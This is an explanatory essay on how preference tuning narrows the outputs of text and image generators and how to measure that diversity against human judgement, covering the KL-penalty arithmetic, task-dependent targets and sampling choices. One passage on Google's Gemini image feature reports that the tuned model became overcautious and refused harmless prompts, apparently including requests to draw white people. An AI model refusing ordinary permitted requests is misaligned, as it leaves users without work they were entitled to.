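# Measuring the Output Diversity of Aligned Text and Image Generators Against Human Judgement

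## What output diversity is and how alignment training changes it

Output diversity is the variety among the texts or images that a generative model produces. It became a research subject of its own once developers began training models on human preferences, which makes answers more helpful but often more alike. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* lists everyday signs such as prose in a recognisable "ChatGPTese" and pictures with "the Midjourney look", named after a popular image generator. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a starker example, in which five separate requests for a joke about coffee all return the same pun about a mugging.

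Researchers call a marked fall in variety after further training *diversity collapse* or *mode collapse* (a mode is a peak in a probability distribution). The apparent size of the fall depends greatly on the measure. Some measures compare pixels or words, others compare meanings as a neural network represents them, and others count distinct answers. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

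### How a generator samples an output

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so a model and a prompt define a distribution over all possible answers, and each run draws one answer from it. Most image generators get their randomness from the noise they start with, which the network turns step by step into a picture that fits the prompt. Different noise gives a different picture.

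A single output therefore shows almost nothing about variety. Measuring variety requires an *output set*, which is several outputs drawn independently from the same model for the same prompt. Most diversity measures take an output set and return one number.

Users of language models can adjust the randomness of the output with a setting called temperature. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, but they can still leave a strong preference for one option. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even choice among several options, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap in log-probability between two options exceeded 14,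 which makes one over a million times as likely as the other. At a temperature of 2, a gap of 14 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

### The stages of alignment training

A *base model* is a generator that has only been pretrained. For a language model, pretraining means learning to predict the next token across a large body of text. An *aligned model* is a base model that developers have trained further on demonstrations, human preferences or reward signals.

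Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of those answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if every prompt comes with a single answer, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with probability one. In practice, however, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a model can be narrower or more varied than the data it should match, depending on the model and the dataset, and SFT can bring it closer in either case.

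Preference tuning starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that has the same mathematical objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO directly raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with larger adjustments when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order.

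Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards bases the reward on an automatic test instead of human preferences. A program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether code runs correctly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent side effect: the model succeeds more often on a single attempt, but becomes less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. This would be expected if the attempts had become copies of one another. Developers now often use several training stages in sequence. Olmo 3, an open family of language models, goes through SFT, DPO and then checkable rewards. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the stage at which Olmo 3's output diversity falls depends on the training data.

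Reward tuning follows the same pattern in image generators. An automatic judge scores the pictures, and training shifts the generator towards those that score well. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), for example, uses a judge that scores pictures against written criteria. Its training objective includes a penalty for drifting from the pretrained generator, partly to guard against mode collapse.

### Variety for one prompt and variety across prompts

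Output diversity can mean how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, or how much its answers to different prompts differ. The first matters to someone who asks for ten stories about a doctor. Someone who reads a model's answers to hundreds of unrelated questions may notice that they all sound the same, which is a lack of the second. A model with one fixed answer to each question has no variety for any single prompt, though its answers to different questions may differ widely.

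*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of diversity in terms of any measure D that scores a set of outputs. *Per-input diversity* is the average of D over the output sets for many prompts. *Across-input diversity* is D applied once to a set of outputs, one from each prompt.

Their main experiment compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model that summarised Reddit posts, one trained with SFT only and one with SFT followed by RLHF. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and scored their diversity by distinct word sequences, similarity of meaning, and how often one summary contradicted another. On wording and meaning, the RLHF model had much lower per-input diversity than the SFT model. Its across-input diversity was also lower, but by a much smaller margin. The contradiction measure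 showed no meaningful difference in either kind of diversity.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the reward model alone could account for the loss of diversity across prompts. For each prompt, they generated 16 summaries with the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, with no further training. The chosen summaries varied across prompts in wording and meaning at least as much as ordinary SFT output, so the drop seems to come from the reinforcement learning and not just from the reward model.

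This early, careful study showed that RLHF reduces both kinds of variety, but its scope is narrow. It compares RLHF with an SFT model, so it leaves out whatever variety SFT had already removed. The finding also depends on the measure. In initial experiments on general instruction-following, the same team saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, and noted that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which can distort the scores.

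### Why preference tuning narrows the outputs

Suppose developers trained a model to maximise reward and nothing else. The best strategy would be to find the single highest-scoring answer and give it every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the point that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the tuned model's probabilities move away from those of a *reference model*, typically the model as it stood after SFT. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. The objective has a known optimum, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

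$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r its reward, and π the probability that a model gives the answer. The ideal tuned model multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of r/β, so a small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and 60% of people prefer A. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the odds that people prefer A to B equal exp(r(A) − r(B)). The odds here are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Tuning with β = 0.1 multiplies this gap by ten, which raises the odds to the tenth power, 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. The tuned model therefore gives A about 98% of the time and B about 2%, although 40% of people prefer B.

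| Share of people who prefer A | Tuned model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The model reproduces the split among people only at β = 1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived this two-answer case in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and put the usual β between 0.01 and 0.1. The arithmetic applies to trivial choices as well as contested opinions. If raters lean slightly towards one name for a character, the ideal tuned model will nearly always use that name. Slocum and colleagues show a DPO model whose stories about a doctor repeatedly use the name "Dr. Amelia".

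When two answers earn exactly the same reward, however, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the tuned model keeps the reference model's odds between them. Such ties are normal with checkable rewards, because every correct answer earns the same reward. A correct but unusual solution therefore stays as rare, relative to the common one, as it was before tuning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that with a weak penalty and equal checkable rewards, the objective itself tends to specify a distribution with a single peak. On this view, narrow outputs can result from optimizing the objective correctly.

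The formula describes where ideal training ends, and actual runs may end elsewhere. It implies that a larger β should keep the model closer to the reference and so preserve variety, which Rafailov and colleagues give as one purpose of the penalty. But when Kirk and colleagues raised β, per-input diversity fell further. I know of no settled explanation, so I would not infer a model's diversity from its training settings.

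Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at the course of training. They study a simplified model that picks from a fixed list of answers, with no KL penalty. The push that each answer receives equals its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Of two equally good answers, the more common one gets the larger push and its lead grows, as long as the model still gives some probability to worse answers. If every answer earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. The case without a KL penalty is relevant in practice because Olmo 3's final training stage doesn't use one.

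*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also accounts for limits on what the network can represent. The ideal distribution might keep all the correct answers in their original proportions and drop the wrong ones, but the network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. With a small β, training then favours whichever achievable model is right slightly more often, even if it no longer produces most of the correct answers.

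Another cause is the preference data. Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators favour familiar text, a habit they call typicality bias. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that human raters had marked as equally correct, using the probability a base model gives a text as a proxy for its familiarity. The more familiar answer tended to be rated more helpful. Moving from one standard deviation below the average familiarity gap to one above it raised the predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. Equally correct answers are not necessarily equally clear, so some of this preference may be for better writing.

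If typicality bias is real and adds a bonus to the reward of α times the answer's log-probability under the reference model, then among equally good answers the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and three equally good jokes with reference shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 end up with shares of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The penalty alone would have left these shares unchanged. A small β magnifies the bias, just as it magnifies a slight majority. Both explanations can apply to the same model.

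### Putting a number on variety

Measures of diversity mostly build on one of two ideas: distance between outputs, or the number of different kinds among them.

To compute a distance between two texts or images, researchers usually turn each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained network assigns so that similar items lie close together. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions in which two such lists point:

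$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the calculation is the same. A common diversity score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs in an output set. Kirk and colleagues used this score to measure variety in meaning.

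To count kinds, a person or program must first sort the outputs. *Entropy* then summarises how evenly the outputs spread over the kinds. If kind i has share pᵢ, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when all outputs are of one kind. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same entropy, called the *effective number*. For shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, H is about 1.04 and the effective number is 2.83, a little under three because one kind is more common than the others. The typicality bias in the joke example lowers it to 2.38. In the example with answers A and B, tuning lowers it from 2 to 1.09.

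Both calculations depend on which differences are counted. Suppose a model tells three jokes, and two of them are the same pun in different words. The set has an effective number of 3 if the jokes are grouped by exact wording, but 1.89 if the two versions of the pun are grouped together. With an embedding, a similar choice is implicit in what the network learned to place close together. Researchers have to decide on other grounds whether to count variation in wording or only in content.

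Human judgement sets two requirements for a measure of output diversity. The measure should rank sets of outputs by how varied people find them, and it should count the differences that people want for the task. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model that asserted it in half of its answers would be noticeably more varied than one that never did, but people asking a factual question don't want that variety.

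## Deciding which differences between outputs should count

Two answers to the same prompt can differ in vocabulary, tone, plot, opinion and other ways. Researchers have to decide which of these differences to count before they choose a measure.

### Form and content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, divide the variety in a set of texts into *content diversity*, variation in what the texts say, and *form diversity*, variation in how they say it. Their example is the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set of answers includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" Another includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Both sets vary in wording, but the answers in the second set all give the same message.

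Content can vary in sentiment, viewpoint, or how closely an answer sticks to the question. Form can vary in syntax ("Someone took it from me" or "It was taken from me") and in word choice, including register, or level of formality ("How are you?" or "Sup bro?"). A measure can target any of these. If a researcher counts the different sentiments in a set of film reviews, ten enthusiastic reviews get the lowest possible score, even if each praises something different.

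It is easy to vary form without varying content, since any message can be paraphrased in many ways. Tevet and Berant consider it almost impossible to vary content without varying form. A sentence in a given context nearly always carries only one message. If a model's answers are word-for-word identical, their content is identical too, but different wording is weak evidence of different content. Changing a single word can also change the content a great deal. Replacing "lived" with "died" in the last line of a story reverses the ending.

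The choice of which differences to count affects results. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) tested diversity measures on sentences about everyday situations and found low agreement between measures of form and measures of content.

Images can also differ in content or in style. Ten pictures of one doctor in one pose might range from watercolour to pixel art, while ten photographs in one style might show ten different doctors. Variety of style can matter to users too. In *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues, 2025), eight people described how they look for reference images, and five mentioned variety of style.

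### How the task changes the wanted variety

People want varied outputs when they ask for ten stories, but not when they ask for the product of 7 and 8. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort requests into eight categories and define what counts as a meaningful difference for each.

| Task | Example | Difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
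| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary six-sided die | Another option |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Another method |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution or method |
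| Encyclopaedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Other creative elements, such as genre, theme or tone |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another view |

In some categories, part of an answer should vary while the rest stays fixed. Ten solutions to the divisor problem could use several methods, but they should all reach the same number.

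A measure that ignores the task can count mistakes as diversity. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or asked for "different" responses to questions with one correct answer, they got about two distinct answers in every five responses. At most one of those answers can be right, so the added variety consisted of errors.

Sorting the prompts takes some judgement. Two of the researchers independently categorised 200 prompts and disagreed on 11. Three commercial language models matched the human categories for 82% to 86% of prompts, but two smaller open-weight models matched only 56% and 46%. In an automated benchmark that used a model to sort prompts, these mistakes would affect the scores.

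To test whether the categories matched human perception, Jain and colleagues split 22 professional data labellers into two equal groups. Everyone marked the same 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". One group judged whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different, without further definition. The other group saw the definition for the relevant task category. The pairs covered seven of the eight categories, because several labellers lacked the mathematics to judge solution methods.

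The majority votes of the two groups correlated at 0.90, so the definitions come close to what people already regard as a meaningful difference. Within each group, labellers agreed about 90% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67. Agreement was 99% for questions with one correct answer but only 74% for creative writing, where measures of variety are most needed.

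The 0.90 may be somewhat inflated. Both groups had a training session with one labelled example from each category, so even the group without definitions had seen how the researchers applied the categories. The pairs also came from one model, and the researchers chose relatively short responses. More importantly, the labellers judged only whether responses differed, so the claim that people want variety in stories but not in factual answers, though plausible, comes from the researchers' reasoning about each task.

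### Requests with more than one purpose

A single request can call for consistency and variety at once. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, describes four "normative contexts", each with a different reason to welcome or reject variation:

- **Epistemic:** the aim is factual accuracy and sound reasoning, so conflicting answers are a fault.
- **Interactional:** the aim is to be useful and engaging, and variety usually helps.
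- **Societal:** the aim is fair representation, and uniform outputs can erase groups of people or reduce them to stereotypes.
- **Safety:** the aim is to keep to the rules however a user phrases a request, so consistency is a virtue.

Dhingra applies the framework to the question "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" All answers should agree on the medical facts and avoid recommending dangerous doses, but the user also benefits from seeing a range of treatments. A useful target would therefore specify variety in the treatments and consistency in the facts about each one.

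That range can appear across several answers or within a single one. If a model lists the same six treatments every time, a measure that compares whole answers would score the outputs near zero for diversity, although each reader sees all six options. Dhingra reports that current models tend to produce such consolidated answers. Whether this counts as a loss of variety depends on whether people will read one answer or many.

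The framework is conceptual, and Dhingra acknowledges that it identifies conflicts without resolving them. In medicine, for instance, leaving out a patient's age and race can avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate, and researchers still have to decide which aim takes priority.

### How much variety to aim for

The simplest target is as much variety as possible, but it rewards irrelevant outputs. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* points out that a random set of sentences can look diverse in both form and content. A model that ignored its prompt could therefore score higher than one that answered it. Even if every output is acceptable, maximum variety is the wrong target for a model meant to reproduce how a population answers a question.

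The spread found among people is a more demanding target. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model with its target through the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If answer i has share pᵢ, then

$$C(p)=\sum_i p_i^2, \qquad R=\frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{target})}$$

A ratio R above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than the target does, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied, or *over-dispersed*. Suppose 90% of people give one answer and 10% give another, so that C is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A model that gives each answer half the time has a C of 0.5, so R is about 0.61. Its effective number of answers is 2, compared with 1.38 for the people. A plain diversity score would therefore rate the model above the population it misrepresents. But R compares only the amount of variety,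 not which answers are common, so a model that reversed the two shares would still score a perfect 1.

The researchers applied this ratio to four instruction-tuned models with two to four billion parameters, asking them to answer survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. On three large surveys, three of the four models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The researchers then compared the models' Python programs with human-written solutions that a judging system had accepted, measuring similarity by code structure. The median ratios for code ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and two models were too varied. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, had been too uniform on all three surveys.

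The same model can thus be too uniform for one target and too varied for another. However, some of the extra variety in code may have come from programs that didn't work, because the human programs had all passed, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

A human target also requires choosing which people to use. All three uniform models had higher ratios on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, than on the two American surveys. And people make mistakes that nobody would want a model to copy. One way to keep those mistakes out of the target is to use only accepted programs as the reference.

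Sometimes a researcher can state the target distribution without human data. For example, each face of a die should come up one time in six. For most other tasks, someone has to choose the proportions and defend them. The person making the request can also choose them, as in Varif.ai, an image tool that Michelessa and colleagues built. The user names an attribute, such as the colour of a car, and the tool suggests labels, sorts the pictures by label and shows the counts as a bar chart. The user then drags the bars to the desired proportions, and the tool generates a new set to match.

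### Variety that people see but do not want

People may notice a difference immediately and still object to it. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the app's apparent refusal to draw white people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become overcautious and refused harmless prompts.

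A measure that counted demographic groups would have given those pictures a high score, and viewers would have agreed that the people in them looked different from one another. Viewers objected because the added variety contradicted the historical setting in the prompt. Researchers who asked raters only whether the pictures differed would have missed that objection.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this kind of error with 756 groups of participants in historical events. They asked image generators to draw each group, labelled the faces with an automatic classifier that had seven racial categories, and compared the results with labels drawn from Wikipedia. Without a request for diversity, DALL-E 3's pictures showed on average about 1.3 more racial groups than the historical record supported. Adding an instruction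 to show diversity raised the excess to between 2.0 and 2.2, depending on the wording.

Some of that excess may come from misclassified faces, which would add groups that aren't in the picture. But misclassification affects pictures made both with and without the instruction, so it is less likely to explain the increase. Two annotators checked 130 of the historical labels and judged about 93% to be correct.

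A target that depends on the prompt can penalise both too little variety and too much. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 prompts that leave gender and race open and 40 that imply one or the other. They score each model on *recall*, the share of the appropriate groups that appear, and *precision*, the share of the groups shown that are appropriate. A model that draws only men for "farmer" covers one of two genders, so its recall is one half. If a model draws both women and men for "pope", its precision for gender is one half.

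Most of the nine generators tested had high precision and low recall, meaning they rarely added unsuitable variety but often left out variety that belonged. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but lower precision than the others. It also came first on the combined score, which weights both equally. Someone illustrating history lessons has reason to weight precision more heavily and might choose a different model.

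### Whose idea of representative

People who want representative pictures may still disagree about which ones are representative. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The images showed six kinds of everyday object, such as cars, cooking pots and plates of food. Some were photographs from the three regions, and others came from two image generators. In one task, annotators marked the regions where they thought similar objects or backgrounds could be found.

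People often accepted ordinary images of their own region as representative when outsiders did not. Outsiders were often more willing to accept stereotypes, such as rural scenes with rudimentary buildings for Africa or meat and potatoes for Europe. One respondent in Southeast Asia looked for "classy or elegant" European backgrounds.

These disagreements make a majority vote risky. Each image had one annotator from each region, so two outsiders could outvote the only person who lived in the region shown. Hall and colleagues recommend collecting judgements from inside and outside the region and reporting the disagreement between them. But where annotators live is only a rough guide to what they know. Some searched for pictures online before answering, and people from the same region disagreed about whether some real photographs showed a cooking pot.

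### Who should set the target

The main argument for letting users set the target is that no fixed list could anticipate what they want. Michelessa and colleagues interviewed eight people, who were looking for such things as poses of a falling monkey and designs for a red concrete building. They often wanted uneven proportions. For example, one wanted a manhole in the centre of most pictures and in a corner of a few. When the same people tried Varif.ai, three kept a small share of a style they didn't want, for comparison.

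In a later test with 20 participants, the tool produced more varied sets of images than typing prompts alone. The average diversity score, which measures how widely the images spread out in an embedding space, was 0.65 with the tool and 0.45 without it. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers told participants which attributes to vary, but was only 0.71 when they also specified exact proportions, many of them uneven. A set can therefore follow the user's instructions more closely and still get a lower diversity score.

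One argument for a fixed social standard is that the people depicted usually have no say in the prompt. Users may not notice that a group is missing, and those from elsewhere may accept a stereotype as accurate. Some participants using Varif.ai also struggled at first to think of attributes to vary. Many users will never specify any variety, so someone has to choose what they get by default. Researchers can also compare different models against a fixed standard.

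Fixed standards involve debatable choices too. Friedrich and colleagues count only men as correct for "president of the United States", because no woman has held the office. That choice suits a history book but not a film-maker casting a fictional president.

The most workable rule seems to be that a generator follows the user's explicit instructions, keeps to the facts when the user wants a factual picture, and uses a social standard for whatever the user leaves open. Raghavan describes much the same division. A request for someone walking a dog should produce a range of people, while a request for a particular kind of person or a historical setting should produce what the user asked for. Under this rule, a director could ask for a racially mixed cast of Vikings, but the generator shouldn't produce one unless asked.

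### Writing the target down

A written target needs to specify five things before anyone scores an output. The table shows them for a story prompt and for an image prompt that Michelessa and colleagues used in their test.

| Decision | "Write a short story about a doctor" | Pictures of doctors for a children's book |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What are the outputs for? | A writer wants ten drafts and will develop one | An illustrator wants ideas |
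| 2. What must stay the same? | A doctor is the main character, and the story is short | Every picture shows a doctor |
| 3. Which differences count? | Plot; new names or rewording alone do not count | Gender, race, place and style |
| 4. How much variety is right? | As much as in ten stories by different human writers | 75% women and 25% men; equal thirds Black, Asian and White; 50% hospital, 25% home visit, 25% office; 70% photographs, 30% cartoons |
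| 5. Who checks it? | Writers, who say whether two plots differ and whether they would want both | The illustrator, and people from the groups shown |

For the story prompt, suppose three of the human writers use one plot, two use another, and the remaining five each use their own. Ten stories make 45 pairs, and 4 of those pairs share a plot. If seven of the model's ten stories use one plot, two use another, and one has its own, 22 pairs share a plot. The collision ratio is 22/4, or 5.5, so the model repeats plots far more often than the writers do. Changing the doctor's name in every story would not change the ratio, because only plot is being compared. With so few stories, the ratio is only a rough estimate.

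For the image prompt, a set of 60 pictures should include 45 women and 15 men. An even split would raise the effective number of genders from 1.75 to 2 but miss the target. The set should also contain 30 hospital scenes, 15 home visits and 15 offices. These counts would still be right if every man were in an office and every woman somewhere else. If the illustrator wants to see women and men in every setting, the target also has to specify combinations of gender and setting.

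## Drawing samples that can be compared

The way researchers sample outputs can change the measured diversity as much as the choice of model does, and some common sampling methods favour either base or aligned models.

### Prompts with room for several answers

A prompt with one acceptable answer can't show whether a model has lost any variety that people want. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) made open-ended prompts from programming-competition problems by deleting the task and keeping a description of the input, an example, and a function's name and argument types. One prompt describes the input only as up to 30 datasets of four real numbers each, so the model has to decide what to compute from them. The final set had 108 programming prompts and 100 story prompts.

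Per-input diversity is an average over prompts, so the mix of prompts affects it. The Olmo 3 base model that Karouzos and colleagues tested produced about 6.9 effective kinds of output per story prompt but 2.0 per algebra problem. A benchmark with a larger share of story prompts would make the same model look more varied.

### How many outputs to draw

Independent outputs need separate runs, because a model that writes ten answers in one conversation has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats writing several answers in one conversation as a technique for increasing diversity and compares it with other methods.

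The number of distinct answers grows with the number of outputs. If answer i has probability pᵢ, it appears at least once in n independent outputs with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of distinct answers is

$$E[\text{distinct answers}] = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each. In ten outputs, the common answer is almost certain to appear and each rare one has a 9.6% chance, so ten outputs contain about 2.0 distinct answers on average. In 100 outputs, each rare answer has a 63% chance of appearing, and the average rises to about 7.3.

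| Outputs drawn | Expected distinct answers | Distinct answers per output | Chance that two outputs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Wang and colleagues drew 10 outputs per prompt, Karouzos and colleagues 16, and Shypula and colleagues 32. Their counts of distinct outputs would therefore differ even for the same model and prompt. Dividing by the number of outputs drawn doesn't fix this, because the ratio falls as the sample grows. Shypula and colleagues show that it tends to zero for any model with a finite number of possible answers.

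The estimated chance that two outputs differ has the same expected value at any sample size, but it is noisier in small samples. In this example, about 35% of ten-output sets would contain only the common answer and score zero. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise.

Small samples also limit how many distinct answers can be counted. Wang and colleagues found an average of 8.13 distinct answers in ten outputs from a Llama 3 base model and 2.58 from its aligned version. Because the base model's count is close to the maximum of ten, the true gap could be much larger. For example, in ten outputs, a model with 1,000 equally likely answers would show about 10 distinct answers and a model with three would show about 3. In a hundred outputs, they would show about 95 and 3.

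The *Vendi Score* also can't exceed the number of outputs, K. It is calculated from a table of similarities between all pairs of outputs, divided by K. The table's K eigenvalues, numbers that summarise its structure, add up to one, so they can be treated as shares. The score is an effective number, the exponential of the shares' entropy. That entropy is at most ln K, so the score ranges from 1 for identical outputs to K for completely dissimilar ones. A score of 6.9 from 16 outputs therefore isn't comparable with one from 10 outputs, or from 100.

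A sample can miss variety even when its score is far below the ceiling. If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, the Vendi Score equals the effective number of answers. For the model in the table, the score approaches 1.74 as the sample grows, but a set of ten containing the common answer nine times and a rare answer once scores only 1.38.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

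Decoding settings determine how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs normally give the same answer. *Ancestral sampling* draws from the full distribution. *Nucleus sampling*, or top-p, draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a top-p of 0.7 keeps two of them and a top-p of 0.95 keeps three.

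*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares these methods on a single OLMo model, so the differences between them come entirely from decoding. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct was 0.323 with greedy decoding, 0.534 with nucleus sampling and 0.572 with ancestral sampling, compared with 0.709 in the training data.

High temperatures can produce unwanted variety. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), two measures of vocabulary came reasonably close to human levels at a temperature of 1.0. At 1.2, the text's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable it is to a language model, had risen from about 38 to about 7,000.

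A comparison between a base model and an aligned model can use matched or recommended sampling settings. With matched settings, both models have the same temperature and top-p, so any gap in diversity comes from their probabilities and shows what training changed. With recommended settings, each model uses the values its developers advise, which shows what users are likely to get. An aligned model could look less varied under recommended settings only because its developers advise a lower temperature.

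Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model, although the recommended values for the base model are 1.0 and 0.7. They found that, compared with the recommended settings, the matched settings lowered the base model's diversity by an average of 18% in wording and 11% in embedding distance. SFT on reasoning examples lowered embedding distance by 62%, so the choice of settings can't explain most of that fall. But for one set of news summaries, the matched settings raised the base model's embedding distance by 10%, possibly because the higher top-p outweighed the lower temperature.

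A more informative comparison covers a range of temperatures and plots diversity against quality. Wang and colleagues score each method by the area under its curve and by its share of the best trade-offs that any method achieved. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) tested 11 temperatures from 0 to 2 on translation and summarisation. Quality stayed fairly stable up to 1.0 and then fell sharply, while diversity generally kept rising. Researchers can use such curves to compare two models' diversity at equal quality.

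### Prompt format

A base model continues whatever text it receives. An aligned model is usually trained to reply to text formatted with a *chat template*, markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Giving both models identical text may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. Sumita and colleagues gave every model plain text without a template, and the aligned version of Qwen 2.5 did worse than its base model at both translation and summarisation. They think the missing template is the likely cause. Using the template for both would instead disadvantage a base model that had never learned to follow it.

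One remedy is to include a few worked examples in the prompt, which guide a base model toward the intended kind of text. But examples can also change the behaviour of an aligned model. Shypula and colleagues used three prompt styles: no examples, two examples, and two examples with step-by-step reasoning. When they added two examples to the story prompts for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the stories' average quality fell from 69 to 36 out of 100, and their average dissimilarity rose from 29 to 50. Testing only one prompt style could have led to a very different conclusion about this model. Researchers should therefore try several formats and check the quality of the outputs before comparing their variety.

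### Output length

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) states that conclusions about diversity are unreliable unless they account for text length. This matters especially for aligned models because they give longer answers. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) notes that longer texts reuse more of a limited vocabulary, so the share of distinct word sequences falls even when the content stays varied.

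If a writer picks words at random from a vocabulary of 5,000, about 95% of the words in ten 50-word answers will be distinct. In ten 500-word answers, only 63% will be, although the writer chose them in the same way.

Karouzos and colleagues use a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD (an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens). If the outputs contain T n-grams, of which U are distinct, and the vocabulary has V entries, then

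$$\text{EAD}=\frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right]}$$

The denominator is the number of distinct items expected from T random draws. The random writer would score about 1 at either length. Real texts don't use every word equally often, so the correction is only approximate.

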